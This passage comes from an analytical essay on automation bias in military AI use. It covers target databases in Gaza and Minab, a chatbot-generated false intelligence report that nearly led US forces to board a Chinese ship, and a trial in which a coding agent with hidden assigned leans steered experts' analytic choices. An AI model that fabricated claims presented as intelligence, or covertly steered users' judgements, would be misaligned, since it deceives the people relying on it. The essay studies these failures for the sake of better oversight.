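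| Minab: Maven's recommendation | Reportedly | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, as the site was already on file | Unclear |
| Minab: no alert from Maven | Reportedly, as some staff expected one | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Possible omission error |
| Minab: warnings of old data | Yes, according to CNN | No | – | – | Under-reliance |

According to the officers, Lavender meets all four conditions, though there is some doubt about the last. That one depends on whether the same officer, given the same man's file without a score, would have called him a militant. The officer surely would not have done so for someone who merely shared a militant's name. But the officers knew the error rate and had permission to ignore it, so the bias was mainly in the rules. Patriot crews had been in a similar position, because Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

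The old record in Minab also meets every condition if a database entry counts as a machine output, since the staff got it from a system. But a person made the judgement in it, so the staff were trusting an earlier colleague, much as people at Deir ez-Zor trusted the first analysts' tag. This is better kept separate from trust in an algorithm, because someone who distrusts AI completely could still believe an old record, so training soldiers to doubt AI would not have helped the staff in Minab.

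In the bottom row, commanders overrode correct warnings, which is the opposite of the usual worry about machines. If CNN's sources are right, relying more on a simple automatic message would have made people in Minab safer, as comparing coordinates would have for people in Kunduz.

One way to separate the causes is to ask which change would have prevented each strike. In Gaza, without the Lavender algorithm, the wrong names that only it had put forward would not have been listed. More time per name would have removed some of them if officers had used it to read the files. In Minab, the building would have stayed in the database without Maven, but updating the record would have removed it. More time would have helped only if reviewers had checked something other than the record.

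An officer can suspect that an entry is wrong and still approve it because the commander wants 1,000 targets by morning. Both accounts allow for this, and a log of approvals would look the same whether or not the officer trusted the entry. Asking officers straight afterwards how confident they had been would help distinguish those who believed the entry was right from those who had given up arguing.

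### What changed in Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), summarising another Bloomberg report from September. The system can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official databases, and Pentagon officials say it doesn't select or remove targets on its own.

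These changes give staff the check that some of them thought they already had. How much it helps depends on the information the software uses. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 planned targets are out of date, and that reviewers who read every entry used to catch half of them, leaving ten errors. If the software flags 15 of the 20, and reviewers read only the flagged entries and catch all 15, five errors remain, so the list is better even though reviewers no longer read most of it. But if the software has little information beyond the old database and flags only four, reviewers who trust it leave 16 errors, more than before.

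Planting errors, such as known schools and clinics under old military labels, would show which of these is happening. Staff would also need a way to correct the official database, because a flag that stops one strike leaves the wrong record in place for the next list.

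## What happened when analysts began to use chatbots?

A person produced the outdated record behind the Minab strike, but a chatbot can also write a false entry. Chatbots run on large language models, which compose text by choosing one likely word after another, so an answer can read smoothly even when nothing in the sources supports it. Unlike a detector, a chatbot also writes finished sentences, which an analyst can pass on unchanged.

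### From bans to 1.5 million users

At first, many managers in intelligence agencies kept generative AI away from their analysts. In November 2023 and February 2024, the American think tank SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute held workshops in Washington and Canberra with national security and technology experts. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) reports that managers in both countries had chosen to "ban, or severely limit" the technology. They worried about its limitations and the lack of clear legal and policy guidance, and some doubted that it could add much to the work of highly trained analysts. Where they allowed it, they kept it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents.

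A ban can deprive an agency of right answers, and it stops managers from finding out how many chatbots would have given. It isn't under-reliance in the strict sense, because analysts can't reject an answer they never asked for. SCSP thought the managers' technical and legal concerns were well founded at the time, but urged them to plan for the models of the next three to five years. It also wanted to automate parts of the analysts' work, and suggested that the review of analytic reports could probably be more efficient because it involves a lot of human redundancy.

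Not everyone shared this caution, even early on. Fortune (2024) reported that in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, a contractor used generative AI to summarise evidence for potential criminal cases in an operation involving the Defense Intelligence Agency.

By 2026 the policy had reversed. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* recounts that in January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to "unleash experimentation" and give AI models to the Pentagon's three million personnel at every level of classification. In June, 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). That figure covers everyone from accountants to pilots and doesn't show how many were intelligence analysts.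 *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency "simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach". By then a chatbot's mistake had brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese ship, though this did not become public until September.

### A ship in the Middle East

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September, citing four anonymous people familiar with the episode. It happened in the spring, during the war with Iran. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) gives the sequence in some detail:

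1. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command.
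4. US forces prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

All four people described plans to intercept the ship, but fewer supported the other details. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes the CNN story at length, shows that two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another person said military aircraft were in the air. Only one person called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The remark about a war is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the officials halted the operation and the ship continued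 its voyage.

CNN had no official account to compare with what its sources said. Raw Story says the command and the Pentagon declined to comment, but Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that they did not respond.

### The analyst

The four sources did not explain how the chatbot got from a cargo list to a nuclear weapons programme, but an invented example shows one way it could happen. Suppose the manifest lists forty crates of vacuum pumps, which both uranium enrichment plants and food packagers use. An intercepted call mentions the shipping company, and a news article says that the same company once traded with Iran. All three facts could be true, and a chatbot could combine them into a claim that appears in none of the three documents, that the ship is carrying pumps for a nuclear programme.

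A screener can check a detection box by looking at the picture under it, but to check a sentence like this one, the analyst would have to open all three documents and notice that the last step is missing. It isn't public whether the chatbot listed its sources or the analyst opened any of them. The Maritime Executive reports only that the analyst did not detect the error.

The mixture of sources may also have made the claim look stronger. The model had used both open-source and secret material, so a reader could have mistaken a single unsupported inference for the kind of corroboration that the British officials wanted.

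### How the chatbot dropped out of the record

The second use of AI was to format the report, and Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Formatting a report is easier than judging a cargo, and cautious managers might well have allowed such a narrow task in 2024. Managers who approve tasks according to how hard they are for the model would miss the risk, because even perfect formatting can obscure where the content came from.

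Knowing that a conclusion came from a chatbot can change a decision even when every reader behaves sensibly. Suppose that standard reports of this kind are right nine times in ten, that a chatbot's unchecked conclusions are right five times in ten, and that a commander would board a foreign ship only if at least 70% sure. If the report mentions the chatbot, the commander waits for more evidence, but otherwise the commander is 90% sure and orders the boarding.

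The damage also spreads to other reports. If analysts based a fifth of all reports on unchecked chatbot conclusions without saying so, the share of correct reports would fall from 90% to 82%. Readers who noticed the decline could not tell which reports had caused it, so they could only trust all of them a little less, including those by analysts who had checked every source.

According to The Maritime Executive, commanders treated the report as accurate. The analyst worked for a command responsible for special operations in the Pacific, but the ship was in the Middle East, so the officers who planned the boarding had probably never worked with the analyst and may have known little about them. Even a reviewer as demanding as the one in Dorton's interviews has to know about a tool before asking analysts to test it. British readers could also be unaware of a tool, since UK assessments combine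 doubts about a model into a single phrase of probability.

News reports also differ on who discovered the error and whether the analyst or the chatbot made it. In the CNN text that Slashdot quotes, officials discovered the problem in the analyst's report. In The Jerusalem Post's version, published the next day, an analyst discovered it. The summary line of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, whereas CNN attributes it to the chatbot.

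### The check that worked

The officials caught the error in time, but *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) points out that CNN's account doesn't explain exactly how. A rule may have required someone to check the original sources before any boarding, in which case the same check would protect the next ship. Or one officer may have felt uneasy and called the analyst, which might not happen another time.

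There is some reason to suspect the second. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that there are no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying targets, according to The Maritime Executive. Schuler adds that each organisation uses its own systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The headquarters that stopped the boarding may still have had a good rule of its own. The sources also didn't say how many earlier errors there were.

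The officials had one ship to consider, and preparing aircraft and a boarding team takes time. The planners of the first day of strikes on Iran had far less time for each target. People who check only when an operation is large and politically dangerous would not have checked most of those targets.

SCSP's suggestion about review looks riskier after this case, though not clearly wrong. It isn't public whether several people reviewed the report before it circulated or nobody did. If several people reviewed it and all of them passed it, the redundancy did little good. If nobody reviewed it, the military had already dropped a step that might have caught the error.

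### The ship against the four conditions

The analyst and the commanders need separate columns, because only the analyst is known to have seen the chatbot's answer as a chatbot's answer.

| Condition | The analyst | The commanders |
|---|---|---|
| A machine output reached them | Yes, directly | Yes, inside a standard report |
| It was wrong | Yes, according to CNN's sources | Yes |
| Contrary evidence was within reach | Probably, but not public | Only if they asked how the analyst had made the report |
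| They would probably have judged otherwise without it | Probably, unless the analyst already suspected the ship | Almost certainly |

This case comes closer to automation bias than most of the military cases. The output was an explicit but wrong claim that nearly led to an armed operation. Keating writes that it "would appear to be a textbook example". That is a reasonable guess, but the analyst wrote "probably" in two of the four entries.

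The third condition is uncertain because nobody has said what the officials found. If they compared the report with the manifest, the analyst could have done the same and had contrary evidence from the start. If they had to ask another agency or call the shipping company, the analyst may have had no evidence against the claim, only a lack of evidence for it. Schuler reports that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't infer from the cargo what the officials found.

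The fourth condition depends on why the analyst asked about this ship. An analyst who already believed it was smuggling might have asked whether the cargo could serve a nuclear programme, and a chatbot could correctly answer yes for many industrial goods. That would be confirmation bias. If the analyst asked only what the cargo was, and learned of a nuclear programme from the answer, that would be a much clearer case of automation bias.

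After Deir ez-Zor, investigators had to reconstruct who believed what from interviews. That could be easier when an analyst has used a chatbot, because any log the system kept would show the analyst's questions word for word and in order. The military has not published such a log.

The commanders, like the staff at Deir ez-Zor, trusted a colleague. Training them to doubt chatbots would not have helped, because they did not know one was involved.

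*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A public chatbot would not normally have access to secret intercepts, so a government system seems likelier, unless the analyst pasted secret material into a public website. Because the model is unknown, the incident is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. The Maritime Executive notes that the newest models are less likely to invent results but can still be wrong.

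### Bad sourcing before AI

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs the Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doubts that this kind of failure is new. She told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't tell colleagues how uncertain their data is or ask where it came from. But she thinks the tool makes the problem worse, because "with AI, it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see where the data came from.

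This is an opinion from experience, and it fits what is known of the ship. An analyst who neither checks a source nor mentions it could cause the same trouble with a rumour. The difference with a chatbot may be the effort it saves. Before chatbots, a careless analyst who wanted to combine intercepts, a manifest and open sources into a convincing report had to spend hours reading them, and might have noticed that they didn't fit together. Readers could also take a polished report as a rough sign that someone had done that reading. With a chatbot, an analyst can produce an equally polished report in a few minutes.

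Intelligence officers have been arguing about these tools in opinion essays published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. The essays are not studies of how analysts behave. Martin's *AI and expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers can't attend another government's meetings or watch its missile sites, so they delegate both observation and interpretation to an intelligence service. On this description, the analyst in the ship case delegated the interpretation again, to a chatbot, and the commanders who depended on it never learned this.

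Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, worries more about delay. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, he proposes investments and policy changes to rebuild intelligence work around software, and warns that without change the agencies could become obsolete before they realize it. Ratcliffe's remark about a risk-free approach follows the same reasoning.

The two worries are hard to compare because people hear about a false report that put aircraft in the air, but not about a real shipment that an analyst without a chatbot missed. The case of the Chinese ship is therefore good evidence that chatbots can cause serious errors in intelligence work, but little evidence on whether agencies would make fewer errors without them.

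*Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* recommends labelling AI use in reports, which should appeal to both sides because it slows analysts down very little. With labels, the commanders would have known what they were reading. But if most analysts use AI for something, a general notice that AI was used will soon appear on nearly every report, and readers will give it as little weight as the warnings about old target data. A useful notice would have to specify whether AI corrected the spelling or identified the cargo.

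## How far can interviews and investigations reveal reliance?

Interviews, like labels on reports, are useful only if analysts know how much of a judgement came from the machine and are willing to say so. Most of what is known about reliance in working units comes from people's own accounts, and people seldom describe accepting a wrong output themselves. An experiment from October 2026 shows how much these accounts can leave out.

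### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, ran a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, employs two of the researchers, and the third is in its fellows programme.

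The task concerned an invented farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. Participants had to estimate from the data what the service did for productivity, then recommend rolling it out or ending it. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) adds that the board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% but had not said what it meant by productivity. Participants therefore had four choices to make, each between two defensible options:

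- measure the harvest per hectare, or per unit of operating cost;
- compare how farms changed after joining with how other farms changed over the same period, or compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences;
- estimate the effect on the farms that had joined, or on the whole membership;
- count every farm equally, or give big producers more weight.

Any one of these could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

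For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. A fifth flip decided its lean on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, falsify nothing and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Nobody told the participants about the leans, and none of them guessed, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) from the German site KIberblick.

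On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. About 86% of people chose an option when the agent favoured it, and only about 14% did when the agent favoured the other one, so the agent's influence was 72 percentage points. If some choices simply followed the agent and the rest ignored it, then 72 in every 100 followed it, and half of the other 28 matched it by chance.

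Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. The agent's lean at that step shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which could be chance in a group of 50. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mostly through the earlier steps.

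### What the fifty said about it

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated an argument the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

An interviewer who talked to these people an hour later would have heard good reasons, in professional language, for choices that a coin toss had largely determined. Low self-reported reliance is therefore weak evidence that reliance is low. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, also concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

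Participants who left the agent out of their explanations may still have been aware of its influence. They were explaining why a choice was right, and "the agent suggested it" is a poor answer to that question. People may also have social reasons to keep quiet. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Pavlick, 2026), an exploratory survey, found that community norms and the fear of losing credit shaped people's willingness to disclose AI use, often regardless of how much the work felt like their own. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along, but either way an interviewer hears too little about the machine. Since 48% did not rate the recommendation as more their own, some participants would have revealed something if asked directly about the agent's influence.

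Professional skill doesn't seem to make people aware that they are being influenced. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and their sentences shifted towards the number they rolled. It also describes a study in which 50 professional mammography readers read cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled were worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool.

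Users' good opinion of a tool also does not show that its advice was good. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises a trial in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about money or personal problems. Some advisers were secretly meant to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds of people preferring it roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of those who consulted the neutral adviser called it helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the two kinds of misleading adviser. A manager who surveyed only the users of a misleading tool would have found about four in five satisfied and left it in use.

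### Would intelligence staff do the same?

The 86% figure should not be applied to an intelligence unit. Automation bias requires a wrong output, but both options in each choice were defensible, so following the agent's lean was not in itself a mistake. A screener shown a box around a rock can look at the rock and may notice the error, whereas there is no error to find when a statistician chooses between two respectable methods.

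Expertise may protect people better where answers can be wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and checked the agent's work. In the coin-flip trial, by contrast, neither experience, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Both results could hold if expertise helps people spot bad work but does little against a one-sided case for good work.

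The participants also knew their methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, whereas an analyst who has read daily reports on one militia for years has opinions of her own. No lives depended on what the participants concluded about the farms. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

Some of the differences suggest that a real unit might do worse. Coin flips assigned the leans, so they varied between participants and roughly cancelled out across the group. Without an assigned lean, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Twenty analysts in one agency who use the same model could therefore all lean the same way, and a supervisor would probably take their agreement as confirmation.

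The participants also had decent reasons to rely on the agent. Only 6% of the analyses done with it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. That comparison is weak because the group without AI was only 11 people, six of whom produced seriously flawed analyses, and all 11 had opted out of using it. Still, someone who has just watched an agent write an hour's worth of correct code might reasonably listen when it recommends a method.

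The gap between what people did and what they said does carry over to intelligence assessment. Analysts often face choices with two defensible answers, such as which reports to discount or which year to use as a baseline, and they too have to justify their choices in their own words.

Interviewers can work around some of this. Because participants remembered their decisions well, an interviewer can start with the decisions, asking what the analyst thought before opening the tool and what else she considered, and ask about influence later. An analyst who can't answer either question has revealed more than she would by rating her own reliance. In the trial, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of the choices. People also remain the best source on things they have no reason to hide from themselves, such as a redesign that removed the raw data or a colleague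 who never checks. Researchers still need a record from the system to compare with these accounts.

### One investigated failure each

Investigators can order people to testify, replay the video and read the radio log, which academic interviewers cannot do. But they begin work because something went badly wrong, so they see the failure and not the unit's ordinary work.

Suppose two units have each had one failure that led to an investigation. Unit A had handled 1,000 machine outputs and Unit B 100,000. The two reports could be identical, including their recommendations, even though Unit A had 100 times as many investigated failures per output.

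| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated failures | 1 | 1 |
| Outputs handled | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Investigated failures per 100,000 outputs | 100 | 1 |
| Chance that an accepted error comes to light | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Accepted errors this implies | 10 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs received | 20 | 10,000 |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted | 50% | 10% |

Accounting for the number of outputs handled makes Unit A look a hundred times worse. But if Unit A works in a city full of journalists and Unit B in a desert, Unit A's errors are more likely to come to light, and both units may have accepted wrong outputs at the same rate, 1% of everything they handled. If Unit B's software was also much less accurate, its analysts were catching nine errors in ten while Unit A's caught half. Only the last row measures over-reliance, and an investigation normally supplies only the first.

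Knowing the number of outputs for the failed unit alone isn't enough either. If a hundred units like A each have 1,000 outputs and the true rate is one disaster per 100,000 outputs, on average one of the units will have a disaster. Investigators there will find one failure in 1,000 outputs, a rate a hundred times too high, because they visited only because of the disaster.

Knowing the outcome also changes how an investigator reads the file. Once everyone knows that a building was a hospital, the two messages expressing doubt about the target stand out among the four hundred others. Judging the people who overlooked them requires knowing how often such doubts appear in the files of correct targets. For example, if 5% of targets are wrong, and doubts are recorded for 60% of the wrong targets and 30% of the correct ones, a recorded doubt raises the chance that a target is wrong from 5% to about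 10%. That may well be enough to justify another look before bombing, but the doubt is much less damning than it seems afterwards.

As with the child on the Kabul video, it would be fairer to give the file to reviewers who don't know the outcome, mixed in with files from strikes that went as planned. If they approve the bad target as often as the original team did, the procedure is probably at fault.

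Many investigators must also decide whether anyone deserves punishment, which gives witnesses a reason to choose their words carefully. People in the coin-flip trial mentioned the machine too little, but an officer facing discipline might mention it too much, since "the system had it as hostile" shifts some of the blame. If approving an output without review was itself the offence, the officer might instead insist on having reviewed everything personally. Testimony could therefore overstate or understate reliance, and the report will rarely show which.

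### Who talks to reporters

Several of the most important cases, including Lavender and the Chinese ship, are public only because people talked to journalists. People who disclose secret work risk their careers and possibly prison, so they usually have a strong motive, such as conscience, a grudge, interest in a rival programme, or a wish to see software blamed instead of colleagues. An analyst who finds the tool moderately useful and checks it most days has no reason to contact a reporter. Officials who brief journalists on how many targets a system can process want it to look successful. Reporting therefore tends to overrepresent the worst experiences and the most favourable claims.

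Readers can't check who an anonymous source is, whether the source was present at the events described, or what is in the rest of a quoted document. They also can't tell how many independent sources there are. If four people each read the same internal summary of an incident, their agreement confirms only what was in the summary. Good reporters ask about this, but they can seldom publish the answer without exposing someone.

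These are reasons to treat details such as times and percentages as approximate, and to check the first report, since retellings tend to present one officer's habit as the whole army's practice. Leaks are still useful, because in both cases the armed forces had volunteered very little.

### What secrecy removes

When a unit tests whether its analysts accept false detections, the result probably stays classified, whether it is reassuring or embarrassing. If ten units ran the same test, the public might hear only about the one that later bombed the wrong house, or only about the one whose general chose to publicize a good result. Psychologists have a similar problem because journals prefer striking results, but they can search for unpublished studies.

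Even inside the unit, there is little or no record of the machine errors that analysts quietly correct. An analyst who sees that a box drawn by the software contains only a tractor, and correctly moves on, leaves at most a click behind. Calculating how often analysts accept wrong outputs requires a count of these rejections as well as a count of the wrong outputs they accepted.

### Counting instead of asking

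Other fields have found ways to count how people respond to machine outputs, and the best-developed example is Threat Image Projection at airports. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the US Federal Aviation Administration's plan to have X-ray machines randomly display fictional images of guns and other threats during ordinary shifts and record how screeners responded. The machine later tells the screener that the image was a test. Many airports now use the technique.

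A fictional gun in a suitcase tests whether people notice things, but intelligence units would need a different mixture of planted items. The closer parallel is Maguire and Dunn's test plan for the CTX 5000, a scanner that raises an alarm when it detects possible explosives. Screeners had to tell real threats from innocent bags that set off the alarm, and the plan was to plant fictional bombs among those bags. A screener who cleared a fictional bomb would have rejected a correct alarm, which is under-reliance. An intelligence unit could test for under-reliance by planting known vehicles with correct boxes, alongside the false and deleted boxes used to count commission and omission errors.

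Estimating the rate for a whole unit doesn't take a large sample. If analysts accept 30 of 100 planted false boxes, the unit's true acceptance rate is probably between 21% and 39%. One analyst who accepts three of ten could have a true rate between about 7% and 65%, so the scores are too imprecise for managers to rank individuals by them.

A log of overrides would be easier to collect. For each output, the system would record when the analyst opened it, what she decided, and whether she changed anything. If she also had to enter her own view before the output appeared, the log would show each time she changed that view after seeing it. Companies already study usage on a large scale. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from some 235,000 people, using methods meant to protect their privacy. Such records show what people did, but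 not which outputs were wrong.

Blind second readings can also help establish whether the person would have judged otherwise without the output, which is the hardest condition to establish in any single case. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. An intelligence unit could pick 5% of its items at random and give the raw material to a second analyst who never sees the machine's output. Suppose the machine was wrong on 100 of these items, and the first analysts made the same mistake on 40 of them while the blind readers made it on 10. The output then caused about 30 of the mistakes. Nobody could say which 30, but that wouldn't matter much to a unit deciding whether to change its screens or staffing. Second readings take up a lot of analysts' time, and where two readers disagree, someone still has to find out who was right.

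Near-miss reporting would reveal some of the mistakes that staff quietly correct. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes that nearly led to accidents. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. A similar system for intelligence staff might have collected the earlier errors that CNN's sources mentioned in connection with the ship. It would not show how often mistakes happen, since a rise in reports may mean more mistakes or just more honesty, and people can report only the mistakes they notice. The reports would be most useful for deciding what kinds of false item a unit should plant.

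### Should anyone plant false items in real operations?

Somebody might act on a planted error. A false launcher in a live video feed could reach a pilot by chat message within seconds, before the system had revealed the test. This risk probably rules out planting errors in feeds that support troops under fire, where testers should use recorded footage and exercises instead. Target lists and finished reports move more slowly, so the system can remove a planted entry as soon as the reviewer has decided on it, before the list or report goes to anyone else.

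Planted entries could also survive by accident. The building in Minab shows how long a wrong record can last, and an analyst may copy a false entry into her notes before the system withdraws it. A hidden tag on each planted item would let software search for leftovers every night, but the search would miss any sentence someone had retyped. Planting only a few items would keep that risk small but not remove it.

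Planting errors also changes the behaviour being measured. If a system makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs and testers add ten more, analysts meet twice as many errors and will probably become more suspicious, perhaps of correct outputs too. Airports want this effect because it keeps screeners alert. A unit that wants to know how its people normally behave should plant far fewer errors, perhaps one in 1,000 outputs. At that rate, a command that handles 5,000 outputs a day would still collect 100 test results in 20 days.

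If analysts can recognise the fakes, the results will overstate their performance. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image*, planned to check for this at airports by comparing screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on fictional threats with those on real ones. An intelligence unit could make the same comparison using old footage whose contents it has since confirmed. Staff may also resent the deception, but it is easier to accept if managers announce the programme in advance and report results only for the unit as a whole.

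An enemy who learned that analysts accept 30% of false detections would have a good reason to build decoys, so a unit can fairly refuse to publish its current figure. It could still give the figure to an oversight body, or let cleared outsiders work on the data. Anthropic has run a similar pilot with its closed usage data, in which outside groups, including the evaluation organisation METR, could examine data similar to what its own researchers use and draw their own conclusions. The company found that it had to adapt its internal research methods for outsiders and that the arrangement was hard to scale. An intelligence agency would also have to deal with security clearances.
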